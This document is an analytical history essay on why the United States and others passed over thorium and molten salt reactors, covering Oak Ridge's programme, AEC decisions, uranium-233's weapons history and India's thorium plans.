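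The same difficulty affects the comparison between the RBMK and light water reactors. RBMKs have run for nearly 600 reactor-years and had one disaster. Light water power reactors have run for about 15,000 and had two, if the three meltdowns at Fukushima count as one event. If both types were equally dangerous, the chance that at least one of the three disasters would strike an RBMK would be about one in ten. This is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the RBMK is more dangerous. The case against the original RBMK rests mainly on its void coefficient and control rods, whose effects engineers can calculate and measure, and only slightly on the number of accidents.

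Reactors that nobody built in numbers have no such record. The blog post *Technology lock-in accidents* argues that lock-in to light water reactors shut out a much safer alternative, the molten salt reactor, whose core cannot have a steam explosion because it contains no water. But molten salt reactors have other hazards, such as corrosion and highly radioactive liquid fuel, and only long operation could show how often these would lead to an accident.

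## The molten salt reactor at Oak Ridge

The American molten salt reactor programme began as an attempt to power a bomber, and about half of the money the United States had spent on it by 1972 was for military work. Critics of light water reactors nonetheless often present the molten salt reactor as the peaceful design that was shut out when the military chose light water.

### From a bomber to a power station

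The idea of a liquid-fuelled breeder is older than the bomber. The physicists who first proposed breeder reactors in 1943 saw recycling the fuel as the main difficulty. Solid fuel has to be taken out of the reactor, processed in a chemical plant and made into new fuel rods. Liquid fuel could flow to the plant and back through a pipe. Rosenthal, Haubenreich and Briggs, leaders of the Oak Ridge programme, recount in *The Development Status of Molten-Salt Breeder Reactors* (1972) that the first work on such a breeder used water as the liquid. In 1949 Oak Ridge set up a programme to develop one, with uranium dissolved in the core and thorium around it.

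The molten salt reactor grew out of an Air Force programme, begun in 1946, to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. The AEC had doubts and asked staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for an independent review. According to Rosenthal (2009), in *An Account of Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Thirteen Nuclear Reactors*, they concluded that the aircraft was feasible but could cost $1 billion and take 15 years. The project became Oak Ridge's largest activity for several years. Wadsworth (2008) recalls in *Alvin M. Weinberg* that Weinberg, who became the laboratory's director in 1955, cheerfully admitted that the aircraft was a thoroughly impractical idea. But the project paid for reactors and laboratories that Oak Ridge could use for other research.

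Engineers first planned an aircraft reactor with solid fuel in thin steel tubes, cooled by liquid sodium. They worried that the tubes would fail in the heat, and their calculations showed that xenon in the core might make the power rise as the reactor grew hotter. So they decided to dissolve the uranium in a molten fluoride salt. Such salts are chemically stable, radiation does not damage them when they are liquid, and they do not need high pressure because their boiling point is far above the temperature of a jet engine. The engineers had already ordered the moderator blocks, so they ran the salt through the channels they had designed for the solid fuel.

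The Aircraft Reactor Experiment ran for nine days in November 1954 and produced up to 2.5 megawatts of heat. The salt left the core at about 860°C. When radioactive gas leaked from a hole in the filling line, the staff used a construction compressor to blow the gas into an uninhabited area about 300 metres away.

Interest in the aircraft began to fade in 1956, and Weinberg hired Herbert MacPherson to find out whether the same technology could run a power station. *The Molten Salt Reactor Adventure* (MacPherson, 1985) calls the civilian programme "in reality a continuation of the old military program". It inherited about $60 million worth of research, including Hastelloy N, a nickel alloy that resists hot salt, and a method of recovering uranium from used fuel.

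Like the Navy with water reactors, the Air Force paid for molten salt reactor materials that nobody else needed yet. But the Navy kept ordering reactors for decades, while the Air Force never had an aircraft that could use one. When utilities began ordering large plants in the 1960s, water reactors had been in service at sea for years, and the only molten salt reactor that had ever operated had run for nine days. Since both designs had a military sponsor, the sponsor's continued orders mattered more than the military origin itself.

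### The experiment of 1965–69

By the late 1950s the AEC was supporting more kinds of reactor than it could afford to develop. In 1959 it asked a group of outside experts to compare three liquid fuels, in which the uranium was dissolved in water, liquid bismuth or molten salt. The group judged that salt had the best chance of working, and the AEC dropped the other two. In Oak Ridge's own water-based reactor, uranium had come out of solution, collected where the liquid in the core moved slowly, and apparently overheated until it melted holes in the vessel.

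MacPherson then heard a rumour that the AEC might pay for some "quick and dirty" reactor experiments at less than $1 million each. As he remembers it, he wrote a proposal that night that estimated the cost at $4.18 million. The AEC accepted it, and the estimate doubled once engineers worked out the details. Accounting rules allowed the laboratory to build a reactor of up to 10 megawatts without a separate appropriation. The designers aimed for 10 megawatts but miscalculated how well the salt would transfer heat, so the reactor reached only 8.

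The Molten Salt Reactor Experiment first sustained a chain reaction on 1 June 1965 and ran at full power a year later. After the usual early faults, it ran without interruption for one month, then three, then six. In 1968 the staff took the original uranium out of the salt in four days and replaced it with uranium-233. The reactor was the first to run solely on that fuel. By the time it shut down in December 1969, it had sustained a chain reaction for 17,655 hours, equivalent to about 13,200 hours at full power.

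Those hours mattered because few people outside the programme had believed that anyone could run and repair a machine full of hot, highly radioactive liquid. However, the experiment did not breed fuel, because the team had left thorium out of the salt to keep the reactor simple. Its uranium-233 came from a production reactor, the type the government used to make nuclear materials. The experiment therefore showed that a molten salt reactor could run on the fuel made from thorium, but not that it could make that fuel. It also generated no electricity, and a radiator released its heat into the air.

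### How the planned breeder would have worked

In a breeder, the salt would have contained both thorium and uranium-233. Each uranium-233 nucleus that absorbs a slow neutron yields about 2.2 new neutrons on average. One has to keep the chain reaction going, and another has to be absorbed by a thorium nucleus to replace the uranium-233 just used. That leaves only about 0.2 of a neutron to cover all losses and make extra fuel. The designers calculated a breeding ratio of 1.06, meaning 106 new fissile nuclei for every 100 consumed. To reach that ratio, the reactor could lose only about 0.14 of a neutron for each one absorbed by uranium-233.

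The main threat to this margin was protactinium-233, the stage between thorium and uranium-233. It decays into uranium-233 with a half-life of about 27 days. If a protactinium nucleus absorbs a neutron before it decays, the reactor loses both the neutron and the uranium-233 that the nucleus would have become. The plan was to take protactinium out of the core quickly, let it decay elsewhere, and put the uranium back.

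About 55,000 gallons of salt would have flowed through the core each minute, with less than one gallon of that going to a chemical plant next door. There, fluorine would first turn the uranium into a gas. The remaining salt would then come into contact with liquid bismuth containing a little dissolved lithium. The lithium would pass into the salt and the protactinium into the bismuth. A further step would remove the rare earths, fission products that absorb neutrons, before the uranium went back into the salt. Helium bubbles would carry off the xenon separately.

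At that rate, all the salt would have passed through the plant every ten days. A protactinium nucleus left in the reactor lasts about 40 days on average before it decays. If the salt mixed well and the plant caught all the protactinium that reached it, a nucleus would have stayed in the salt for about 8 days on average, and the salt would have held a fifth as much protactinium as it would have without the plant.

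Until the late 1960s, Oak Ridge thought a breeder would need two separate salts, one for uranium and one for thorium, with graphite tubes between them. Building tubes that would survive years of radiation looked very difficult. The bismuth process made a single salt possible, so the breeder could be much more like the reactor that had just run successfully. Rosenthal and colleagues put the breeding ratio at 1.07, with an uncertainty of 0.016 from the physics. Even if the graphite absorbed more xenon than they hoped, they expected to lose at most another 0.01. On their figures, the reactor would still have bred fuel, but slowly. The AEC estimated it would take 22 years to produce enough surplus to double the fuel supply.

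| | Molten Salt Reactor Experiment | Planned breeder |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 8 megawatts | 2,250 megawatts |
| Electricity | None | 1,000 megawatts |
| Thorium in the salt | None | Yes |
| Breeding ratio | Below 1 | 1.06 (calculated) |
| Fuel processing | In batches, with the reactor off | Continuous |
| Heat per litre of core | 2.7 kilowatts | 22 kilowatts |
| Steam generators | None | 16 |
| Working life | 4 years | 30 years |

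### The AEC's evaluation

In 1972 the congressional committee that oversaw the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) approved another $5 million for molten salt reactors but added "a word of caution". It noted that the work had gone on for about twenty years and asked the AEC to decide whether to continue it. That September the AEC published *An Evaluation of the Molten Salt Breeder Reactor* (WASH-1222). *An Evaluation* put total spending at about $150 million, of which about $70 million was for power stations.

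The evaluation estimated that a commercial breeder could require up to $2 billion more from the government. The AEC gave the same figure for any second breeder it might develop alongside its main one, though people often quote it as the price of the molten salt breeder. It was a rough allowance for a large programme, and Oak Ridge's engineers had not calculated it from their design. Still, at $5 million a year the government would have needed 400 years to spend that much, so a commercial plant was impossible without a very large increase in funding.

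Materials were the most worrying problem. After the experiment ended, examiners found that hot salt had left the Hastelloy N with cracks about 0.2 millimetres deep, apparently because tellurium, a fission product, had entered the metal. The cracks did no harm in a small reactor that ran for four years, but a breeder would have exposed its pipes to much more tellurium for 30 years. Neutrons also made the alloy brittle. They damaged the graphite too, so a breeder's operators would have had to replace it about every four years.

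The salt would also have produced about 2,400 curies a day of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, compared with 40 to 50 in a light water reactor. Heavy water reactors of similar size produce even more. But in a molten salt reactor the tritium can pass through hot metal, reach the steam system and escape into the environment.

Researchers had shown that the chemical steps for processing the fuel worked in the laboratory, but nobody had connected them to a running reactor. One step used liquid bismuth, which attacks most structural metals. Molybdenum and graphite could hold it, but both were hard to shape and join. Another step used fluorine and needed a layer of frozen salt to protect the vessel walls.

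Maintenance would have been difficult because radioactive fission products would have spread through pumps, pipes and heat exchangers instead of staying inside sealed fuel rods. Workers would have had to inspect, cut and weld the equipment by remote control. The experiment had been built for remote maintenance, but its staff never had to replace a large radioactive component, so it offered little evidence about repairs in a power station.

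The AEC division that wrote the evaluation also ran the rival fast breeder programme, which is a reason to read the evaluation with suspicion. But Rosenthal and colleagues had described most of the same problems a month earlier, and wrote that the cracking had "hung menacingly over the program" for a year. The two reports differed mainly on the prospects for solving these problems. The Oak Ridge engineers thought solutions were likely and wanted to build a reactor producing 150 to 200 megawatts of heat once they had the basic solutions. The AEC wanted evidence of solutions, and of commitment from industry, before going further.

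Industry had shown some interest. One group of utilities paid for a study in 1970, and a second group, with fifteen utilities and six industrial firms, concluded in 1971 that the technology was good enough to justify a demonstration plant, but neither group offered to build one. The US Atomic Energy Commission gave four reasons: companies had already committed themselves to other reactors, they had far more experience with solid fuel, the molten salt design was less advanced, and it gave them little fuel business.

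The first two are increasing returns of the kind Arthur described. The lack of a fuel business had nothing to do with who paid for the early research. A company that sells a light water reactor can keep selling fuel rods for decades, which Rosenthal and colleagues compared to selling razor blades. A molten salt reactor needs no rods and processes its fuel on site, so manufacturers could have preferred solid fuel even if neither design had had a military sponsor.

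### The rival breeder

The AEC's main project was the sodium-cooled fast breeder, called "fast" because it has no moderator to slow its neutrons. It can produce a larger surplus of fuel than a thorium breeder. The AEC wanted this reactor because the agency expected uranium to run short.

This preference was not inevitable. In 1962 an AEC report to President Kennedy recommended developing breeders. MacPherson estimated that it gave the molten salt breeder about 60 percent as much favourable discussion as the fast breeder, which he found surprisingly generous. The fast breeder's supporters immediately proposed a large programme, but the Oak Ridge team decided not to ask for more money until its experiment had worked. MacPherson thought this prudent at the time, but when the team was ready, the fast breeder needed so much money that nobody wanted to fund a competitor.

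Sodium-cooled breeders had no better an operating record than the molten salt reactor. Rofer notes that two American ones had suffered partial meltdowns, one in 1955 and one in 1966, the year the molten salt experiment began to run well. But the AEC had far more people working on sodium, in many more places, and was already designing large components.

In 1972 Oak Ridge asked for $350 million over 11 years to develop and build a demonstration molten salt breeder. The fast breeder, the AEC's main project, was due to cost about $400 million a year by 1975, more than the whole molten salt plan. The AEC's own studies had found that the expected benefits of breeders were large enough to justify two programmes, though WASH-1222 warned that this finding depended on very uncertain estimates of construction costs.

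Liebowitz and Margolis would ask whether this was an avoidable error. A second programme was affordable, and people at the time had argued for it, so two of the conditions were largely met. However, there is little evidence that the molten salt breeder would have turned out better. Rosenthal and colleagues estimated that it would cost about the same to build as a light water reactor and produce slightly cheaper electricity, but they were advocates comparing an unbuilt design with plants that utilities could already buy. The stronger argument for a second programme was as insurance, because the two breeders differed in almost every respect and a problem that ruined one would probably not have affected the other.

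### Shaw and Weinberg

In January 1973 Milton Shaw, the AEC's head of reactor development, ordered Oak Ridge to end its molten salt work quickly. The laboratory's official history (Johnson and Schaffer, 1992) attributes the order to Shaw's deep commitment to the fast breeder. Layoffs followed, which the laboratory's acting director called the largest and most painful in its history.

Rofer argues that Shaw ran the national laboratories with the narrow focus he had learned under Rickover, although the laboratories were used to exploring several designs and had expected the AEC to consult them. This may be the Navy's clearest influence on what happened to the molten salt reactor. A manager trained in another programme might have kept a small second project going. But the AEC's chairman also supported the fast breeder, so Shaw was carrying out a policy he had not made alone.

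Energy from Thorium, a website that campaigns for thorium reactors, repeats the accusation that Shaw used his position to destroy the laboratory, though its writer admits not knowing whether Shaw intended this. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's 1995 interview *A visit with Alvin Weinberg*, Weinberg said it was "not quite right" that Shaw and Chet Holifield, a powerful member of Congress, had been determined to close the laboratory. He agreed, however, that they had wanted him fired.

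Accounts of Weinberg's departure give different dates because it took more than a year. According to Wadsworth, Union Carbide, which ran the laboratory for the AEC, told Weinberg in 1972 that it was firing him. He took a year's leave and formally resigned in December 1973. The official history describes him in one place as having "retired in 1972". He had therefore lost his position before Shaw ended the molten salt work, and his deputy ran the laboratory throughout 1973.

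Weinberg lost his job only partly for promoting thorium, though its supporters sometimes give that as the reason. Wadsworth emphasizes Weinberg's growing concern about reactor safety, which put him at odds with the AEC. The blog Nuclear Green (2007) repeats Holifield's remark to Weinberg that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy.

In 1995 Weinberg himself gave more weight to other disputes. He said that Shaw was single-minded about building a fast breeder at Clinch River, near Oak Ridge, while Weinberg preferred molten salt and thorium because he thought them safer. Weinberg had also worked with two senators on a plan to turn Oak Ridge into a national environmental laboratory, and Holifield was furious when he heard about it. These explanations are compatible, since Weinberg had opposed the AEC on safety, on breeders and on the purpose of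 his laboratory, and had few allies left in Washington. Nothing in his account suggests that he would have lost his job over thorium alone.

### The second shutdown

The programme restarted a year after Shaw ended it. MacPherson wrote that he never understood why, but the official history offers a likely reason. After the oil embargo of October 1973, Congress put new money into energy research, and some of it went to molten salt. In 1974 Oak Ridge proposed a larger plan, costing about $720 million over 11 years. The government rejected it and closed the programme again in 1976, "for budgetary reasons".

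By then the technical case against molten salt was weaker than in 1972. Researchers had found that they could control the cracking by adjusting the salt's chemistry so that about 2 percent of the uranium was in a different compound. They had also found that the salt in the second cooling loop would capture tritium before it reached the steam. MacPherson complained that nobody in the government had revised the evaluation to reflect this, but he admitted that large components were still at a primitive stage and that further work would reveal new difficulties. The design's immaturity was a good reason not to order a power station in 1976, but a weaker reason to stop research that might have made it mature.

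Shaw's management does not explain the second shutdown well either, because the AEC no longer existed by then. MacPherson blamed the fast breeder's head start and a lack of political support. He thought that only people in Oak Ridge understood the technology, whereas the fast breeder brought contracts to many parts of the country. As a former director of the programme he had reason to blame politics, but the pattern of spending supports his account. The commitment to the fast breeder best explains why the government refused to expand the molten salt programme, which had few defenders in Congress because its support was so narrow.

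The fast breeder failed too. Prospectors found more uranium, demand for electricity grew more slowly than planners had expected, and the United States never completed the Clinch River plant. In 1985 MacPherson thought nobody would need a breeder before about 2035. He now recommended a simpler molten salt reactor that would consume more fuel than it made. An Oak Ridge study had found that such a reactor could run for 30 years on thorium and moderately enriched uranium. It would need no chemical plant to process its fuel, only a way to remove the gases that came off it.

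The AEC had considered that kind of reactor in 1959. But from 1960 it made its support for molten salt depend on breeding, which required the continuous processing plant that later counted against the design. The AEC wanted a breeder because of a civilian forecast about uranium, and neither the Air Force nor the Navy had asked for one. Decades later, Chinese researchers used Oak Ridge's detailed records to build their own molten salt reactor.

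## Whether thorium was dropped because it could not make bombs

When the AEC evaluated the molten salt breeder in 1972, none of the main problems it listed had to do with weapons. But the popular explanation for thorium's neglect is that nobody could make bombs from it. *Thorium myths* (Touran, 2014) lists articles and videos that repeat this and similar claims, including an article in The Economist which said that America "axed thorium research in the 1970s" because thorium was hard to turn into a bomb.

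Robert Hargraves and Ralph Moir, who favour liquid-fuelled thorium reactors, made a more careful case in American Scientist (2010). They trace civilian nuclear power back to Rickover's choice of reactor for the *Nautilus*. They accept that a water-cooled uranium reactor suited a submarine best and was likely to be ready soonest, but add that uranium fuel yields plutonium as a by-product, which the United States wanted for thermonuclear weapons. According to Energy from Thorium's *History*, a 1944 memorandum by the chemist Glenn Seaborg, later chairman of the AEC, effectively ended interest in uranium-233 as a weapons material.

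On this account, the weapons programme paid for uranium reactors and the plants that served them, and utilities later bought the technology that already existed, so thorium could be passed over without anyone rejecting it outright. The argument assumes that thorium could not supply useful weapons material and that this mattered to the people who chose power reactors.

### Uranium-233 as a weapons material

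Reactors can turn thorium into uranium-233, which works in weapons, so the first premise is wrong as people usually state it. *Managing the Uranium-233 Stockpile of the United States* (Alvarez, 2013) reports that the United States exploded a device containing uranium-233 in Nevada in 1955, with a yield of 22 kilotons, about the same as the Nagasaki bomb. The United States used uranium-233 in several more tests up to 1968. One official at a weapons laboratory called it "highly satisfactory as a weapons material".

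Uranium-233 has a serious drawback as a weapons material, as thorium's advocates say. Reactors that make it also make a little uranium-232, whose decay products give off penetrating gamma rays. These endanger anyone who handles the material and make it easier to detect. By 1954 the AEC had studied uranium-233 for weapons and decided not to produce it for them, and Alvarez names the radiation as a major reason. Interest revived in the early 1960s but had waned by 1966.

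Hargraves and Moir regard this contamination as a barrier to misuse. They add that a thorium breeder makes barely enough fuel for itself, so it could not keep running if someone took much of the uranium-233. They concede that a national programme could overcome both obstacles, but think a government would find it easier to enrich uranium or make plutonium. Their argument is plausible for a government starting from nothing, but less reassuring about one that already owns thorium reactors and the plants to process their fuel.

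The protection that the contamination gives also varies. Kang and von Hippel (2001), in *U-232 and the proliferation-resistance of U-233 in spent fuel*, calculated the uranium-232 content for several types of reactor and found that it differed greatly with the reactor's design and operation. They concluded that the resistance of thorium fuel cycles to misuse "depends very much upon how they are implemented". The same is true of plutonium from uranium reactors. Alvarez argues that the contamination in the American stockpile would not stop a determined terrorist. The US government gives separated uranium-233 its highest level of protection, as it does highly enriched uranium.

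Douglas United Nuclear's *LRL interest in U-233*, from 1966, shows what weapons designers thought of uranium-233. Touran describes it as a letter from Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, but its official record describes it as a two-page report by staff from the Hanford plutonium works about a visit to Livermore. They discussed uranium-233 as weapons material, and Livermore wanted to obtain some. Touran takes the document to mean that uranium-233 was better than plutonium only in rare cases, so the laboratory saw no need to switch.

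The visit is hard to reconcile with the idea that Seaborg had settled the matter in 1944, but it supports a weaker version of the first premise. Weapons designers could use uranium-233 but preferred plutonium, which the government was already making in quantity.

One commenter on LessWrong suggested thorium reactors as a source of relatively safe nuclear power that did not create the by-products needed for weapons. Another agreed that such reactors "do not appear to immediately allow nuclear weapons" but replied that the underlying science is dual-use, because an industry able to build them could probably work out how to build bombs. The second commenter conceded too much, since the fuel itself is usable in weapons. The point about knowledge is sound, but it applies to every nuclear industry, so it gives no reason to prefer one reactor to another. India's use of CIRUS suggests that it matters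 more who holds the material and whether inspectors can see it.

### Where the plutonium came from

If power reactors had been chosen for their value to weapons, we would expect them to have supplied the weapons programme. The Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions* covers all the plutonium the American government acquired between 1944 and September 1994, apart from small amounts that remain secret.

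| Source | Tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 production reactors at Hanford and Savannah River | 103.4 | 93% |
| Foreign countries, mainly Britain | 5.7 | 5% |
| American civilian industry | 1.7 | 1.5% |
| Other government reactors, including naval ones | 0.6 | 0.5% |

The last row is hard to reconcile with Hargraves and Moir's account. It covers naval propulsion reactors, Shippingport and many experimental reactors, which together made 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in about forty years, only 0.1 tonnes of it weapon grade. The Navy's highly enriched fuel contained little uranium-238, so it could not yield much plutonium. Plutonium therefore cannot have been a major reason Rickover chose water-cooled uranium reactors.

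The government also shut down nine of its fourteen plutonium production reactors between 1964 and 1971, while the AEC was making its main decisions about civilian breeders. If it had wanted power stations to supply plutonium for weapons, it would probably not have closed most of the reactors it had built for that purpose.

Touran goes slightly too far, however, in writing that commercial light water reactors "had nothing to do with making bomb material". Under a scheme that Congress set up in 1954, the government bought about 0.9 tonnes of plutonium in used fuel from utilities, and until 1983 the law allowed it to use plutonium from civilian industry in weapons. One Hanford production reactor also supplied heat for electricity from 1966, but it used graphite as its moderator, so it does not help explain why light water won.

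### Indian Point drops its thorium

Indian Point 1, a pressurized water reactor in New York State, began operating in 1962 with a mixture of thorium and uranium in its first core. The second core had no thorium. At an IAEA conference in 1963, a delegate asked whether the company had left thorium out for purely economic reasons or because it had expected trouble with it. W. Beattie, answering for the plant, said the reason was "purely economical" and that they had not expected any trouble.

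Touran explains that thorium absorbs neutrons, so an operator who puts it in the core must add more enriched uranium, which is expensive. To recoup that cost, the operator needs enough of the thorium to become uranium-233, and must then burn the uranium-233 in the reactor or recover it afterwards. At Indian Point, less than 1 percent of the thorium became uranium-233, and Alvarez quotes a source calling the cost of recovering it a "financial disaster".

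Government policy affected those economics, though. The AEC owned the enriched uranium, leased it to utilities, and paid them for plutonium. Someone who believes the bomb explanation could argue that weapons money was hidden in the prices Beattie's company faced.

By a rough calculation, the plutonium payments were worth at most 2 to 6 percent of the cost of electricity from a light water plant, enough to tip a close decision but not to explain a large difference. The government paid $10.4 million for its 0.9 tonnes, or about $11.60 a gram. On Hargraves and Moir's figures, a 1,000-megawatt light water plant leaves about 300 kilograms of plutonium in its used fuel for each year at full power. At that price the plutonium would be worth $3.5 million, or 0.4 mills per kilowatt-hour, before subtracting the cost of extracting it. The estimates Cowan collected for light water ran from 6.4 to 19.6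 mills. The government could also have wanted the plutonium for breeder reactors rather than bombs.

American interest in thorium continued after Indian Point. Milton Shaw's division of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission was still studying it in June 1969, when it published *The Use of Thorium in Nuclear Power Reactors* with help from national laboratories and manufacturers. Two gas-cooled power reactors also ran on thorium and uranium. Peach Bottom 1 in Pennsylvania closed in 1974 after many of its fuel elements failed. Fort St. Vrain in Colorado closed in 1989 after hundreds of incidents, including gas leaks and cracked pipes. Much of that trouble came from the reactors' equipment and is weak evidence about thorium as a fuel, but it gave other utilities no reason to try thorium.

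Mujid Kazimi, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in American Scientist in 2003 that Germany, Japan, Canada and Brazil had tried thorium fuels, as had Britain, France and Russia. Most countries later gave them up, which Kazimi attributes largely to disappointing results in water reactors such as Indian Point. Germany, Japan, Canada and Brazil never built nuclear weapons, so a need for weapons plutonium cannot explain why they lost interest. Their decisions were not wholly independent, however, because they could buy uranium fuel and reactors from an industry that the American and British programmes had helped to create.

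### Rickover's thorium breeder

The Navy's reactor organisation, which supposedly chose uranium because it produces plutonium, also ran a thorium breeder reactor. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission approved a project to test whether an ordinary water-cooled reactor could breed fuel from thorium, and assigned the project to Rickover's office. The Bettis laboratory spent twelve years designing and building a new core for the Shippingport reactor.

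The core had 39 modules containing thorium oxide and uranium-233 oxide, and it produced 60 megawatts of electricity in Shippingport's original pressure vessel. A thorium breeder cooled by ordinary water has almost no neutrons to spare for control rods, so the designers had operators control the reaction by moving part of the fuel instead. The designers also put extra thorium around the edge of the core to catch escaping neutrons.

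The reactor ran from 1977 to October 1982, for the equivalent of more than 29,000 hours at full power. Proving that it had bred fuel took another five years because the expected gain was only 1.35 percent (Tessler, Beaudoin and colleagues, 1988). Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory's *Proof of breeding in the Light Water Breeder Reactor* describes how researchers picked 524 fuel rods at random, measured each in two ways without damaging it, and then took 17 apart to check the measurements. The core started with 501.02 kilograms of fissile fuel and ended with 507.98, a gain of 1.39 percent, with an uncertainty of 0.14 percentage points.

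That result shows that the reactor produced more fuel than it consumed, since the gain is about ten times the uncertainty. It is less encouraging commercially, because the surplus was just under 7 kilograms in five years. At that rate, the reactor would have needed 72 such runs to accumulate fuel for a second core. If recycling had lost more than about 1.4 percent of the fuel, the reactor would not have had enough for its own next run.

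Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) examined the project in *The Department Of Energy's Water-Cooled Breeder Program* (1981). The original estimate was $91.5 million, but the government would have spent $518 million by the end of the 1981 financial year, compared with about $5 billion on the fast breeder. The auditors gave several reasons why the fast breeder had priority, including its larger surplus of fuel, its industrial support and the small fast breeders that had already worked, but they did not mention weapons. They also surveyed 76 utilities, industry groups and manufacturers, and 86 percent of respondents had little or no interest in funding a demonstration or providing a plant for one. Officials replied that nobody should expect more interest until the reactor had been shown to breed.

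Rickover had died by the time that proof arrived in 1987. Adams (2012) writes in *Uranium 233 is a valuable resource, no matter what Robert Alvarez believes* that the sponsors stopped the core while it was still running well because they feared losing the money to analyse the fuel. Adams, a former submarine engineer who supports thorium, also notes that nobody had built the factories to produce such fuel in quantity.

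A reactor that started in 1977 is not evidence of motives in the early 1950s, but the project dates from 1965, when utilities were just starting to order large light water plants. In November 1969, according to Energy from Thorium, Seaborg voted for it over the molten salt breeder. Both were thorium reactors, which suggests the AEC had not ruled out thorium for being useless in bombs. In 1993 Seaborg admitted that the agency "may well have erred" in staking so much on the fast breeder and giving the alternatives only token support.

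### When weapons value became a drawback

In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter indefinitely deferred the commercial reprocessing of used fuel, hoping to discourage other countries from extracting plutonium for weapons. If thorium had been dropped only because it was no good for bombs, this policy should have made it more attractive. The GAO reviewed thorium as one of several technical ways to make reprocessing less dangerous, and other governments studied it for the same reason.

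Much of the interest was in "denatured" thorium fuel, in which ordinary uranium dilutes the uranium-233. The two are chemically the same, so chemistry alone cannot separate them. *Thorium Cycles and Proliferation* (1979) still called it "incorrect" to treat thorium as a technical fix. It pointed out that the scientists who first proposed denatured fuel had offered it only as evidence that safer fuel cycles might exist.

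Carter's decision hurt the thorium breeder as well as the plutonium one, because both need reprocessing to recover the fuel they breed. The Department of Energy told the GAO that the two breeders did not differ significantly in their resistance to misuse. Energy from Thorium criticizes Carter for ignoring the protection that uranium-232 gives. Even if that criticism is justified, the policy obstructed thorium because the fuel it breeds could be used in weapons, whereas the popular story is that thorium was dropped because it could not make bombs.

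Alvin Radkowsky, who had been chief scientist of Rickover's programme, later designed a thorium fuel that did not depend on reprocessing. It reused the seed-and-blanket arrangement of Shippingport's first core, with thorium in the blanket. His group calculated that it would produce 80 percent less plutonium than ordinary fuel, and that this plutonium would be poorly suited to weapons. Radkowsky helped found a company to sell the idea in 1992, so by then the lack of weapons plutonium was a selling point.

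### The lead that uranium did have

Touran rejects the bomb explanation but concedes that the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the bomb, gave uranium reactors a technical head start that "has arguably led to their dominance". The project developed uranium reactors because only natural uranium could start a reactor in the early 1940s.

A civilian programme would also have had to start with uranium, but the war increased uranium's lead over thorium. Wartime funding produced large reactors, chemical plants to extract plutonium and factories to enrich uranium, all within a few years and with little regard to cost. Without the war, thorium research might have begun before anyone had invested so much in uranium.

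The lead then grew for civilian reasons. The GAO noted that a fast breeder could start on plutonium from the used fuel of existing power stations. A water-cooled thorium breeder needed uranium-233, which hardly any power station made, so another reactor would have had to produce it first. A converted existing plant would have needed 24 years of operation and 4,700 tons of uranium ore to make enough for one breeder. A plant designed for the job would have needed 18 years and 3,200 tons, plus 8 to 10 years to build. Every uranium plant that utilities ordered added to the plutonium available for starting fast breeders without shortening the wait for uranium-233.

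## Thorium in India and China

India has planned since 1954 to run power stations on thorium, and China has had a thorium programme since 2011. Both countries have nuclear weapons, but both say they are pursuing thorium because they are short of domestic uranium. Neither had to satisfy Rickover's office or American utilities. If the United States passed over thorium mainly because of who paid for the first reactors, thorium should have had a better chance in India and China.

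### Bhabha's three stages

The physicist Homi Bhabha proposed India's thorium plan before the country had any reactors. India's uranium is scarce and low grade, but it has some of the world's largest reserves of thorium, mainly in coastal sands. India had no uranium-233 to start a thorium reactor, so Bhabha planned to make it in a sequence of reactors. *A New Chapter in India's Nuclear Journey* (2026), a government briefing from the Press Information Bureau, describes this sequence in three stages.

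| Stage | Reactor | Fuel it uses | Fuel it makes for later reactors | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy water | Natural uranium | Plutonium | Most of India's reactors |
| 2 | Fast breeder | Plutonium and uranium | More plutonium, and later uranium-233 from thorium | One prototype, started in April |
| 3 | Thorium reactor | Thorium and uranium-233 | Uranium-233 | No power station |

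In the Press Information Bureau's *Nuclear Energy Technology in India* (2026), the government also presents the programme as a way to overcome fuel embargoes. Embargoes probably strengthened India's commitment, but the resource argument came first. Canada ended its cooperation only after the 1974 test, twenty years after Bhabha's proposal.

India's thorium plan was never purely civilian in its effects, because it requires extracting plutonium from used fuel, as India did for its 1974 nuclear test. But this connection to weapons concerns the heavy water reactors at the start of the plan rather than thorium. India already had plutonium and did not need thorium for weapons, so energy supply is the more convincing reason for pursuing it.

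### Why India has taken so long

India's first power reactors, two American boiling water reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, entered service in 1969. India then built most of its fleet around heavy water reactors. It therefore did move away from light water reactors despite their lead, but it did so using a type that Canada had already developed. India had no such supplier for fast breeder or thorium reactors.

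Construction of the prototype fast breeder at Kalpakkam, on the south-east coast, began in 2004. The reactor was supposed to start in 2010 but first sustained a chain reaction on 6 April 2026. *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026), a note from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a research group, puts the cost at 81.8 billion rupees, against an original estimate of 34.9 billion. A minister blamed "first-of-a-kind technological issues", according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian fast breeder reactor*.

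The reactor is designed to produce 500 megawatts of electricity. In August 2026 the government gave the country's nuclear capacity as 8,780 megawatts, the same as in April, so it was not yet counting the breeder.

Kalpakkam does not use thorium yet either. A blanket of uranium-238 surrounds its core and turns into plutonium, and the government says only that thorium will "eventually" replace the uranium. Waiting makes sense because each neutron that thorium absorbs makes uranium-233 instead of plutonium, so an early switch would leave less plutonium for starting more breeders.

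The plant that will recover the plutonium is also late. IPFM reports that it was meant to open in 2014 and that officials now expect it in December 2029. Until it opens, the breeder depends on plutonium from the heavy water reactors.

Even if everything works, a fleet of breeders grows slowly. Suppose each one needs 15 years to produce enough spare plutonium to start another of the same size. India has begun preparatory work on two more 500-megawatt breeders, which would bring the total with Kalpakkam to 1.5 gigawatts. Using only its own spare plutonium, that fleet would reach 3 gigawatts after 15 years, 6 after 30 and 12 after 45. The 15-year figure is hypothetical, and plutonium from heavy water reactors would speed up the growth. But India wants 100 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2047, and breeders can supply only a small part of that by then.

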